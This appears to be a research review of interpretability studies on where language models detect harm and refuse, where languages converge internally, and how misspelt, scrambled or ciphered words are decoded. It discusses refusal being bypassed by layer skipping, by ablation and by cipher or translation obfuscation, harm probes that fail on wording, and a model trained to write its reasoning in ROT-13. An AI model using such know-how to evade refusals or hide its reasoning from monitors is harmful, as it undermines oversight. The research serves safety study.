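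Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 fell on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. Skipping a single later layer also turned a refusal into compliance, but for only six combinations of prompt and layer.

In a separate test, the researchers restored one layer at a time in a layer-skipping version of the model while it processed the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 cut harmful responses from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. This version skips only layers in the second half, so the test provides no comparison with earlier layers. The results suggest that a few layers shortly after the middle help turn a harm signal into a refusal.

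That signal can be separate from the request itself. In one example, the researchers took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing login weaknesses and replaced its last token's state at layer 16 with the state from a harmful counterpart. The model's reply began with a statement that it could not provide tutorials, but then outlined how to repair the weaknesses. The replacement had added a tendency to refuse while leaving the task intact. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect.

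*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) finds a similar gap between recognition and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Movement along the harm direction best distinguished refusals from compliance at layer 9, but the largest contributions to the refusal itself came at layer 18. The change in the model's state that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

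They then added the harm direction while the model processed Indian-language requests that it had wrongly answered. This restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A harm signal that arrives after about layer 11 therefore has much less influence on refusal, as would have to be true for late decoding to prevent refusal.

When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction during only one forward pass, the score of refusing words rose for a few layers, but the effect was gone by the output. The intervention worked only when they added the direction again for every generated token. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before answering, so the direction may have acted through that text. It may have less opportunity to act this way in a model that answers immediately.

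### Why one study finds safety features so late

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, place most safety features in the last third of the layers. They applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three models in eight languages. At each layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a harmless one, and recorded the layers where each group was most predictive. Neither group predicted much in the first third of the layers.

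The table compares their English results with those from the two intervention methods on the same models.

| Model | Total layers | Ablation reduces refusal most (Aziz and colleagues) | Range based on copying states (Hu and colleagues) | Peak of features for harmful responses (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | Peak of features for harmless responses (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 10 | 5–15 | 19 | 23 |
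| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15 | 10–20 | 21 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 | Not tested | 40 | 38 |

Most of the difference probably comes from what the features predict. Upadhyaya and Sikdar labelled each prompt by the model's response, so a harmful request that the model refused counts as harmless. Their main dataset also consists entirely of potentially harmful or unethical questions. A "harm feature" in this study therefore separates questions that the model will answer harmfully from similar questions that it will handle safely. That outcome depends on both recognising the harm and what the model does afterwards, so it should become predictable in later layers than harm itself. They also used the last prompt token, where information about the model's behaviour dominates.

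Ablation and prediction would give different layers even with the same labels, because ablation finds where removing a signal changes the outcome and prediction finds where the information is clearest. Information can stay in the residual stream, or become clearer, well after the layers that use it, so a refusal that begins at layer 10 could easily be most predictable at layer 25.

The late features still affect what the model writes. Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the harm features at their peak layers in Hindi during the first 100 generated tokens, and all three models gave fewer harmful responses. The ablation also made Llama and Qwen drift out of Hindi, while Gemma mostly stayed in it.

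That side effect reflects how close safety features are to features for the language itself. Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured the overlap between languages' feature sets by dividing the number of features two sets share by the number of distinct features in both. Two sets of five features with one in common score 1/9, or about 0.11. Overlap between languages was close to zero in early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. In Gemma's middle layers, the overlap between German and Chinese features for harmless responses reached 0.43.

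In late layers, the extent to which languages shared harm features depended on the model. Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.52 in Qwen, whereas no pair of languages in Llama exceeded 0.08. English overlapped little with the other languages in any model, reaching at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. These values are rough estimates because each set has only five features, so a single match changes the score considerably.

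### Do probes read harm or wording?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to the probe results, arguing that probes for harmful requests mostly learn trigger words and patterns of phrasing.

Their probes scored above 98% on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but failed on other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on one set of harmful prompts detected 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections. With a different training set, it detected 7.5% and 15%. Larger models did not help. With the same training set, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B detected 0.5% and 0.4%. The harmless training examples were mostly instructions and the harmful ones mostly questions, so the probe may have learned to treat any instruction as harmless.

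To test how phrasing affected the probes, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts with harmless content but the same structure, for example by changing a question about making a weapon to one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Individual words also affected the probes, which misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data.

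The comparison between layers gives the strongest reason to doubt claims of early recognition. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 94% to 98% on familiar data but detected only 23% to 33% of harmful requests in AdvBench. Middle-layer probes did slightly better, detecting 32% to 46%. Probe accuracy of 95% at layer 3 is therefore very weak evidence that the model recognises harm there.

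When asked directly, the same models judged harm with 96.5% to 100% accuracy across four datasets. So the information exists somewhere in the computation, but these probes failed to isolate it.

This weakens some of the evidence above more than the rest. The 62 prompts in *SafeDepth* that scored as harmful but received harmful answers might have scored that way only because of suspicious wording. Skipping the layers still changed the outcome, but it is less certain that the model had recognised the harm beforehand. Ablation and copying are stronger evidence because they measure effects on refusal, although refusal could also depend on trigger words.

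Some evidence suggests that the models aren't just detecting trigger words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused every harmful prompt after the trigger words were removed, and the harm probe's score barely changed. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, harmless requests that a model wrongly refused lay near other harmless requests at the last instruction token. Such requests often contain alarming words, so a trigger-word detector would have grouped them with the harmful ones.

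A probe that relies on wording is especially misleading in comparisons between plain and transformed input, because a cipher removes both the trigger words and the familiar phrasing. The probe would succeed in the first few layers on plain English and much later, or never, on the cipher, even if the model recognised the meaning of both requests at the same depth. This result would look the same as late decoding, so researchers need to test the probe on harmless requests with the same phrasing and alarming vocabulary as the harmful ones, in both plain and transformed versions.

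## In which layers do different languages become shared meaning?

A harm detector that developed mainly from English examples can respond to a Yoruba request only if the model's internal state for that request resembles its state for the English version by the detector's layer. So whether a translated request is decoded too late for the detector depends on where in the model different languages come to have similar internal states.

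### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues tested whether Llama-2 works in English even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. English makes up 89.7% of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13%. They needed prompts with an obvious next token that belongs to one language, unlike "an", which is common in English, French and German. They chose 139 Chinese words that are one token long and have a one-token English translation, so the logit lens directly gives the probability of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

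The model had to translate German, French or Russian words into Chinese, repeat Chinese words, or fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. All readings came from the last token of the prompt.

When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the lens showed probability spread nearly evenly over the whole vocabulary for the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, a few tokens held most of the probability, and the English version of the answer was the most likely. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers. The pattern was the same in the two smaller models and in the task with missing words. When the model repeated Chinese words, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when a language has whole-word tokens of its own.

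Most of the middle-layer state has little to do with words, so Wendler and colleagues reject the idea that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They measured how closely the state aligns with the vectors of output tokens, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. The score stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. The logit lens cannot detect the rest of the state, although later layers can still use it.

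In their interpretation, the middle layers work in a concept space, where a state represents, for example, the idea of a flower rather than a word for it. This space lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training data contained much more English. English is a pivot language in the sense that its words are closest to the concepts.

This distinction matters for refusal. If a model translated a Yoruba request into English internally, an English harm detector in a later layer would receive its usual input. If the model only maps the request into a concept space near English, the resulting representation may differ from that of the same request in English, and the detector may respond more weakly.

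### How much does the shared space depend on English?

The amount of English in the middle layers varies between models. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the word itself. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, whereas Gemma's main training language was English. The range of training languages can't fully explain the variation, because Mixtral relied on English more than Llama did even for French and German, which both models were trained on.

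Nouns and verbs went through English most often, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya. The concepts that make a request harmful are mostly in its nouns and verbs, so convergence matters most for those words.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals by adding a vector during text generation. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the output language. The team conclude that the models select content in an English-centred space, since a neutral space should have favoured no language. But English vectors might also work better because the models represent topics more cleanly in the language they handle best.

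In a 2025 study published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show which internal features influence which others on the way to an output. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, much the same features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

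They tested this account by replacing features:

- When they replaced the opposite features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in each language.
- When they replaced the smallness features with ones for heat, also from an English prompt, it produced each language's opposite of "hot".
- When they replaced the early features for the prompt's language, the answer came out in another language.

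These results are stronger evidence of shared meaning than the logit lens provides, because features from an English prompt changed French and Chinese answers in the expected way. However, the synonym test required activating the features at six times their normal level. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

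English still had a privileged role in Claude. The largeness features often connected more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. That may explain why the logit lens shows English words in middle layers. The lens measures direct connections to output words, so it would show a shared concept as an English word if the concept connected most strongly to English.

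In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese to find out whether a shared space needs English. English made up 20% to 90% of the training data, depending on the model, and they trained one more model on equal parts of the other four languages alone. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features read the state at one layer and together reproduce what the feed-forward parts of that layer and later ones add.

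For each feature $f$, the researchers calculated the share $p_l(f)$ of its activity that came from each language $l$, and then the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f).$$

They rescaled this score to run from 0, for a feature that responds to one language, to 1, for a feature that responds equally to all of them. In every mixture, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without a dominant language, although English features overlapped more with those of other languages as the share of English grew. Models with only four layers did not show the pattern, so it may require more than four.

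Translated text does not seem to be crucial either. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares Finnish–English models trained on different amounts of translated text. In all of them, the share of language-neutral neurons peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15.

Harrasse and colleagues also found a possible cause of late decoding. Their tokeniser split many Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had built it from equal amounts of text in each language. The model put the words back together in its first layers, up to layer 3. A language with worse tokenisation might need more layers for this, leaving fewer for recognising harm.

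### How a model translates a word

Translation experiments show more directly how content moves between languages. Much of this work examines attention heads. Each layer has several, which run in parallel, and each has its own way of selecting which tokens to draw on.

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B prompts that asked for the Chinese translation of an English word such as "cloud". They compared these with prompts in which the word "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. They used a form of activation patching to measure how much each component contributed to the correct answer. Fewer than 5% of attention heads contributed noticeably, and most of those were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Removing those heads sharply reduced accuracy, while removing randomly chosen heads changed it by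 less than 2 percentage points.

At the last token of the prompt, where the translation has to appear, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Source heads attend to the word that needs translating.
2. Indicator heads attend to the names of the languages and to punctuation such as the colon, which show that the task is translation and what the target language is.
3. Positional heads attend to neighbouring tokens and help keep track of context and grammar.
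4. The feed-forward parts combine this information. Traces of the source word are strongest in their input between layers 15 and 25.
5. For translations between two other languages, what the feed-forward parts add is closest to the English word in layers 16 to 26. The English similarity then declines as the target word takes over.

The evidence for the English step is limited. Zhang and colleagues followed only one word, "book", from German and Russian into Chinese. They also compared the states with output vectors, so their measurement misses whatever the logit lens misses.

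The source heads also don't show at which layer the model first represents the source word's meaning. They bring information about the word to the last token, mostly from layer 12 onwards, but the word's own position may have held its meaning several layers earlier.

### Separating what to say from which language to say it in

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extend this work to whole sentences. They started with prompts that demonstrate translation through five examples, and damaged the examples in two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so they did not indicate which language to use. In the other, the translations were in the right language but unrelated in meaning to the source sentences. The researchers then restored one head at a time to its average activity on intact prompts.

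Restoring "language heads" helped the model recover from the mixed languages, and restoring "translation heads" helped it recover from the mismatched meanings. Only five to ten heads stood out in either case, less than 1% of the total. The top 5% of heads on the two lists shared a little under a quarter of their members. This overlap is small but larger than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the two jobs are not completely separate.

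Adding the average outputs of about 1% of heads of each kind made the model translate without instructions about as well as it did with them. Disabling the language heads left it unable to answer in the right language. These results held across 20 translation directions, but all of them had English on one side, so the results cannot show whether a translation from Swahili to Hindi would pass through English.

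Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied the order in which content and language emerge. They looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence.

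In this 34-layer model, copying in states from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. States from the same sentence and from an unrelated one had the same effect, so the switch carried no content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same language, copying a state from the same sentence at that layer improved the translation by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while copying one from an unrelated sentence made it 2.4 points worse.

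A multiple-choice reading test showed the same jump much more clearly. Accuracy was 22% after copying the matching state at layer 16 and 71% after copying it at layer 17. With an unrelated state, accuracy never rose above about 26%, which is roughly chance.

When the good run's target was a specific language other than English, the choice of language took effect only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer therefore describe English as a default that the model later overrides. They found the same order in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, although the layers differed.

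The early signal for English is thus a preference about the output language, and at the last token it appears before the content does. Signs of English at layer 16 don't show that the model has translated the request by then. Content becomes effective at the last token at layer 17, but the positions of the source sentence may have held it in earlier layers.

### The interlingua hypothesis

An interlingua is a language-neutral representation between the source and target languages. If models translate through one, they must be able to convert each language into and out of it, but they do not need separate machinery for every pair of languages. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in three ways in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*.

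They began by predicting translation quality from a model's ability in each language alone. Let $t_{ST}$ be the BLEU score for translation from language $S$ to language $T$, which measures how closely the output matches a human translation. If $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's abilities in the two languages, the prediction is

$$t_{ST} \approx \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T + \beta_0.$$

When ability was measured by scores on a multilingual knowledge test, this explained 73.9% of the variation in translation performance for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.0% for Aya-23-8B. Adding the product $l_S \cdot l_T$, as a sign of machinery for particular language pairs, raised the first figure to 74.1% and left the second unchanged. Scores on a grammar test explained only 29.4% and 23.5%, partly because the models had nearly perfect scores in many languages.

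The product term is a weak test, since it would miss a pair that translates unusually well because its languages are similar, such as Spanish and Portuguese. In a better test, they gave each language one score as a source and one as a target, based on its average BLEU. These scores explained 93.2% of the variation in Llama and 87.9% in Aya, which leaves little to be explained by anything specific to a pair.

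The choice of target language also affected translation quality much more than the choice of source language. Average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much across targets as across sources in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya. Models may therefore understand languages that they write poorly, which would help explain how a model can follow a request in a language that was rare in its training data. But BLEU scores depend on exact wording, so they may exaggerate the difficulty of writing. The 18 languages used to predict translation quality are all widely written, so the pattern may not extend to Yoruba.

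Brinton and colleagues looked for causal evidence by estimating how much each attention head helps the model favour a translation that matches the source sentence over one that does not. The most important heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and layers 15 to 20 of Aya, and many mattered in all 56 translation directions tested. Ablating the ten most helpful heads lowered BLEU in all eight target languages, by about twice as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. Ablating the helpful heads also hurt performance on the knowledge test, which involves no translation. The effect on grammar was smaller, so these heads contribute to some other tasks, but not equally to every language task.

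In the last test, the researchers tried to improve the models' Xhosa without showing them any translations. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary text, 80% of it in Xhosa, and another on matched Xhosa and English sentences.

| Model | BLEU before fine-tuning | After ordinary text | After matched sentences | Share of the gain from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
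| TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |

These scores are for translation from Xhosa into English, so the gain came largely from reading Xhosa better. If Llama had depended on mechanisms specific to this language pair, ordinary text should have helped much less. However, both models could already translate some Xhosa, and Brinton and colleagues leave open whether shared representations could have formed without translated text in the original training. They also expect models to have some mechanisms used only for translation.

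### The semantic bottleneck

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose training safety at the layer where languages converge, and they give a way to locate that layer. They translate a set of requests into several languages and record the model's states at every layer. They then group the states by request, with all translations of a request together, and separately by language.

To see which grouping fits better, they use the silhouette score. For a single state, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

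$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which approaches 1 when the state lies much closer to its own group and becomes negative when it lies closer to another. Averaging over all states at layer $l$ gives $S(P_l^{\text{Sem}})$ for the grouping by meaning and $S(P_l^{\text{Lang}})$ for the grouping by language. The semantic bottleneck is the layer with the largest difference:

$$L^s = \arg\max_l \left( S(P_l^{\text{Sem}}) - S(P_l^{\text{Lang}}) \right).$$

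At this layer, the model's representation of "Where is the library?" should be closer to that of its Swahili translation than to that of an English question about baking bread. Near the input and output, it should be closer to that of the other English question.

Yang and colleagues measured the bottleneck in seven models:

| Model | Total layers | Bottleneck layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
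| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

The bottleneck is always somewhere in the middle, but its position varies enough that one model is a poor guide to another. Size doesn't reliably predict the position either, since the bottleneck comes relatively earlier in larger Qwen2.5 models but relatively later in larger Qwen3 models. The choice of translation software made almost no difference. The position in Llama-3.1-8B also agrees with Brinton and colleagues, who found the most important translation heads in layers 13 and 14.

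In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the bottleneck comes four layers after the layer where Aziz and colleagues found that removing the harmfulness direction reduces refusal most. This order fits late decoding, in which the model starts to recognise harm before different languages have fully converged.

But the bottleneck is where languages converge most, and they may share enough meaning for harm detection well before that layer. The layers that Hu and colleagues selected for detecting harm also extend one layer past the bottleneck in both models. A four-layer gap between two rough measurements justifies further investigation but is too small to establish that a translated request reaches shared meaning too late for harm detection.

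A model's middle layers still encode the language of a request, although the name "bottleneck" might also suggest that they discard it. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) compared how the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B represents 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of Spanish and Portuguese sentences were closest to the average state for their own language. The clusters overlapped slightly more at layer 8 but stayed distinct. Martins and Dunn conclude that language dominates content at every layer.

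Their test does not rule out shared meaning, though. Averaging hundreds of thousands of sentences removes most of the content and leaves what the sentences have in common, which is mainly their language. A small but consistent difference between languages would be enough to sort sentences correctly, even if most of each state represented meaning. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that probes could identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues place that model's bottleneck at layer 14, so the same state evidently contains information about both language and shared meaning.

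A harm detector that measures one direction is unaffected by any language-specific part of the state that is perpendicular to that direction. But if part of the difference between English and Yoruba lies along it, the same request could score lower in Yoruba, even at the bottleneck.

### Why the logit lens can make understanding look late

The layer at which languages seem to converge also depends on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same internal states. One was the logit lens, and another fitted a distribution of states for each language at each layer, then calculated which distribution a new state most resembled. With the fitted distributions, languages appeared to mix earlier and English had a smaller role. The logit lens showed sharper differences between languages and more English,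 especially between 50% and 75% of the way through models such as Llama-3.1. Training a tuned lens for each layer shifted the results towards the languages of the task, as Wendler and colleagues had expected.

Comparing a state with each language's cloud of states can also mislead, because the result may reflect script or tokenisation instead of language. Bayazit and colleagues therefore treat the cloud comparison as showing which language's states a given state resembles, and the logit lens as showing which words the model could output from that state.

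In Llama-2-70B, the lens showed no sensible word in the first 40 layers. Wendler and colleagues think that those layers join word fragments and build larger units of meaning, in directions that have little to do with output words. If so, the model could already represent much of the prompt's meaning many layers before the lens shows a sensible word.

The token position adds to the delay because, at the last token, the lens shows candidates for the next word. For a Yoruba question about a library, that might be the first word of the answer, and "library" might never appear there even if the model understood the question.

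If a researcher finds "library" in the lens at layer 20, at the position of the Yoruba word, the model has probably decoded the word by that layer, but it may have done so at layer 8. The late-decoding hypothesis needs evidence that the model did not decode the word earlier. To test this, the researcher could copy the state at the Yoruba word into another prompt, one layer at a time, and look for the first layer at which it makes the model answer about a library.

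## In which layers are misspelt and ciphered words decoded?

A translated request still consists of whole words that may have appeared in the model's training data, but misspellings and ciphers break words up, so the model has to recover them before it can work out what the sentence means. How deep in the model this happens depends mainly on how much of each original word survives.

### Why one wrong letter matters

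*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. If someone types "youneg", the tokeniser splits it into "you" and "neg". The model then receives the vectors for those two tokens, neither of which has anything to do with age, instead of the vector for "young".

Tokenisers split rare words into fragments even when they are spelt correctly. For example, they may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Models therefore need to join the fragments, which researchers call detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", a word the tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian". Because of the causal mask, only the last fragment can draw on all the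 others, so researchers look for the whole word there.

### How early layers join fragments

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested how well the 32-layer Llama-2-7B reconstructs split words. They took words that normally have their own token, split them into fragments, and compared the last fragment's state at layer 30 with the state the whole word would have produced. Some splits matched much more closely than others, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

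They then copied parts of the computation from successful runs into failed ones. In the pair above, both words end in the fragment "or", so information about which word it belongs to can only reach the last position through attention. Copying the attention output at layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs. In pairs that shared their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus brings information about the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the two.

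Splitting a word into more fragments adds only a few layers. Copying the last fragment's entire state closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two fragments and by layer 6 for words in six. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested joined the fragments within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens with a method called RoPE, as Llama does, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word step by step before the full word appears.

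In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used different methods on the same model and found decoding in later layers. They split common words at random and checked, layer by layer, whether the last fragment's state was closer to the original word's input vector than to any other. Words that always take several tokens have no such vector, so for those they inserted the state into a prompt to repeat the word.

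| Input to Llama-2-7B | Method | Where the word can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Common word forced into two fragments | Copying states between runs (Busigin and Pinter) | 80% of the gap closed by layer 2 |
| Common word forced into six fragments | Copying states between runs (Busigin and Pinter) | 80% of the gap closed by layer 6 |
| Word that always takes several tokens | Asking the model to repeat it (Kaplan and colleagues) | Best at layers 5–7, in 64% of cases |
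| Common word forced into two to five fragments | Nearest input vector (Kaplan and colleagues) | From layer 8, peaking above 80% at layer 15 |
| Misspelt common word | Nearest input vector (Kaplan and colleagues) | Peaks at about 40% around layer 15 |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences between the methods. The model has 28 more layers to turn a state copied at layer 2 into the right word, so success shows only that the state already contains the necessary information. The nearest-vector test is much stricter because the state has to resemble the word in its input format. Like the logit lens, it can miss a meaning that the model stores in another form. The repetition test is the most relevant here because it shows that the model itself can use the state.

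On that measure, words split into fragments are mostly decoded by layer 7, before layer 10, where ablation reduced refusal most in the equally deep Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting a correctly spelled word therefore shouldn't usually delay its decoding too long for the model to recognise harm.

Splitting a word into several tokens can prevent the model from recovering it at all. Kaplan and colleagues could not recover about 23% of the naturally multi-token words from any layer. Busigin and Pinter describe a split of "advanced" into "advance" and "d", after which the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". A simple probe at layer 2 distinguished their most successful splits from their least successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94, which suggests that later layers seldom recover a word that the early layers have processed badly.

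### Misspelt and scrambled words

A misspelling adds a second problem, because joining the fragments correctly gives the misspelt word. When Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted one letter, the nearest-vector test found the intended word in at least one layer for 66% of words, compared with 93% when they split words without changing any letters. But the results for both kinds of word peaked at around layer 15, so the errors didn't make recovery noticeably later, at least on average.

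Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, studied more severe scrambling in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They chose words of at least ten letters from 7,556 passages and shuffled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the letters between the first and the last. With half of them shuffled, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". If $o_\ell$ is the state of the original word's token at layer $\ell$, and $s_\ell$ is the state of the scrambled word's last fragment, their measure of semantic reconstruction is the cosine similarity

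$$\text{SemRecScore}_\ell = \frac{o_\ell \cdot s_\ell}{\lVert o_\ell \rVert\, \lVert s_\ell \rVert}.$$

The two states were unrelated at the input, even for lightly scrambled words, and became more similar with depth. At the last layer, the score was close to 1 for words with a quarter of their inner letters shuffled, but only about 0.5 for fully scrambled ones. In the two smaller models, the score was still rising at the last layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell in the later layers, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the model reinterprets them as unrelated words.

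A gradual rise like this would fit late decoding, since a scrambled word would still be only partly recovered at the layers that recognise harm. But the score may not measure meaning equally well at every depth. Wei and colleagues validated it using only the final layer, where a lower score usually went with a larger change in the model's predicted continuation. This provides little evidence about the middle layers. States near the output also increasingly represent the next word. "Relationship" and its scrambled version might therefore become more similar there because both lead to "with", even if the model was no longer getting better at decoding the word itself.

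Surprisingly, replacing all the other words in the sentence with underscores lowered the scores only slightly, even for fully scrambled words. The models seem to rely on the word's surviving letters, and certain attention heads concentrate on the word's own fragments. Attention from the last fragment to these fragments was greater for more scrambled words.

Tsuji and colleagues think that context plays a larger part. They gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), then added stray characters to the definition. To separate the effect of a typo from that of extra fragments, they compared a misspelt "young", split into "you" and "neg", with the correct spelling split into "y" and "oung". They picked out the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos.

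All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 models also had many in the first fifth of the layers, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues infer from earlier research on middle layers that the middle group uses context, but they do not test this directly.

The typo neurons also affect how the model handles correctly spelt text. Disabling them in Gemma-2-2B reduced accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, and on clean ones from 100% to 84%. When the Gemma models answered correctly despite a typo, more of the active typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers than when the typo misled them. In Gemma-2-9B, that range is roughly layers 8 to 17, just before layer 20, where removing the harmfulness direction reduces refusal most. So when the model repairs a typo successfully, it may well do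 so before layer 20.

### Ciphered words

ROT-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "library" becomes "yvoenel". None of the original fragments remain. To decode the word, the model must either have learned how familiar fragments look in ROT-13 or apply the rule to individual letters, even though its tokens often cover several letters.

No published study appears to have tracked a general chat model layer by layer as it decodes ROT-13, Base64 or leetspeak, and the closest research measures something slightly different.

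In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open 80-layer model that reasons in text before answering, to write its reasoning in ROT-13. They trained it on about 85,500 responses, with the reasoning converted to ROT-13 and the final answers left in English. They then tested it on 50 questions about state capitals. One question described the first American woman in space and asked for the capital of her home state.

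The logit lens often showed the English word in the middle and later layers while the model was writing it in ROT-13. It was clearest around layer 58 and much less clear at layer 40. Fang and Marks collected the top words at layer 58 and had a small model clean them up, which let them reconstruct much of the reasoning without knowing the cipher.

This result is about a model writing a cipher, whereas the late-decoding hypothesis is about reading one. A model that is writing can start with the English word and convert it in the last layers, as Llama-2 did when it favoured "flower" before producing the Chinese character, but a model that is reading has to work out the meaning from the ciphered letters. The English word at layer 58 is the one the model is about to write, so it doesn't show in which layer the model would decode "yvoenel" in a user's request as "library". To continue from its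 own earlier ROT-13 notes, the model must also have read them to some extent, but this measurement doesn't show in which layers.

Fang and Marks also caution that they made only a small adjustment to the model, using translated versions of its own English reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep its English processing intact. They add that a model that developed a code during reinforcement learning might not think in anything close to English, and its code might not correspond to English letter by letter.

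In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing that a model can read ciphered words. They replaced words in product reviews with unrelated ones and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each review was positive. In one version, a given word always had the same replacement, such as "apple" for "school", so the model could in principle learn the cipher from the examples in the prompt. In the other, the replacement changed each time. With 20 examples, the model was right 72.3% of the time with the consistent cipher and 64.7% with the random one. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%.

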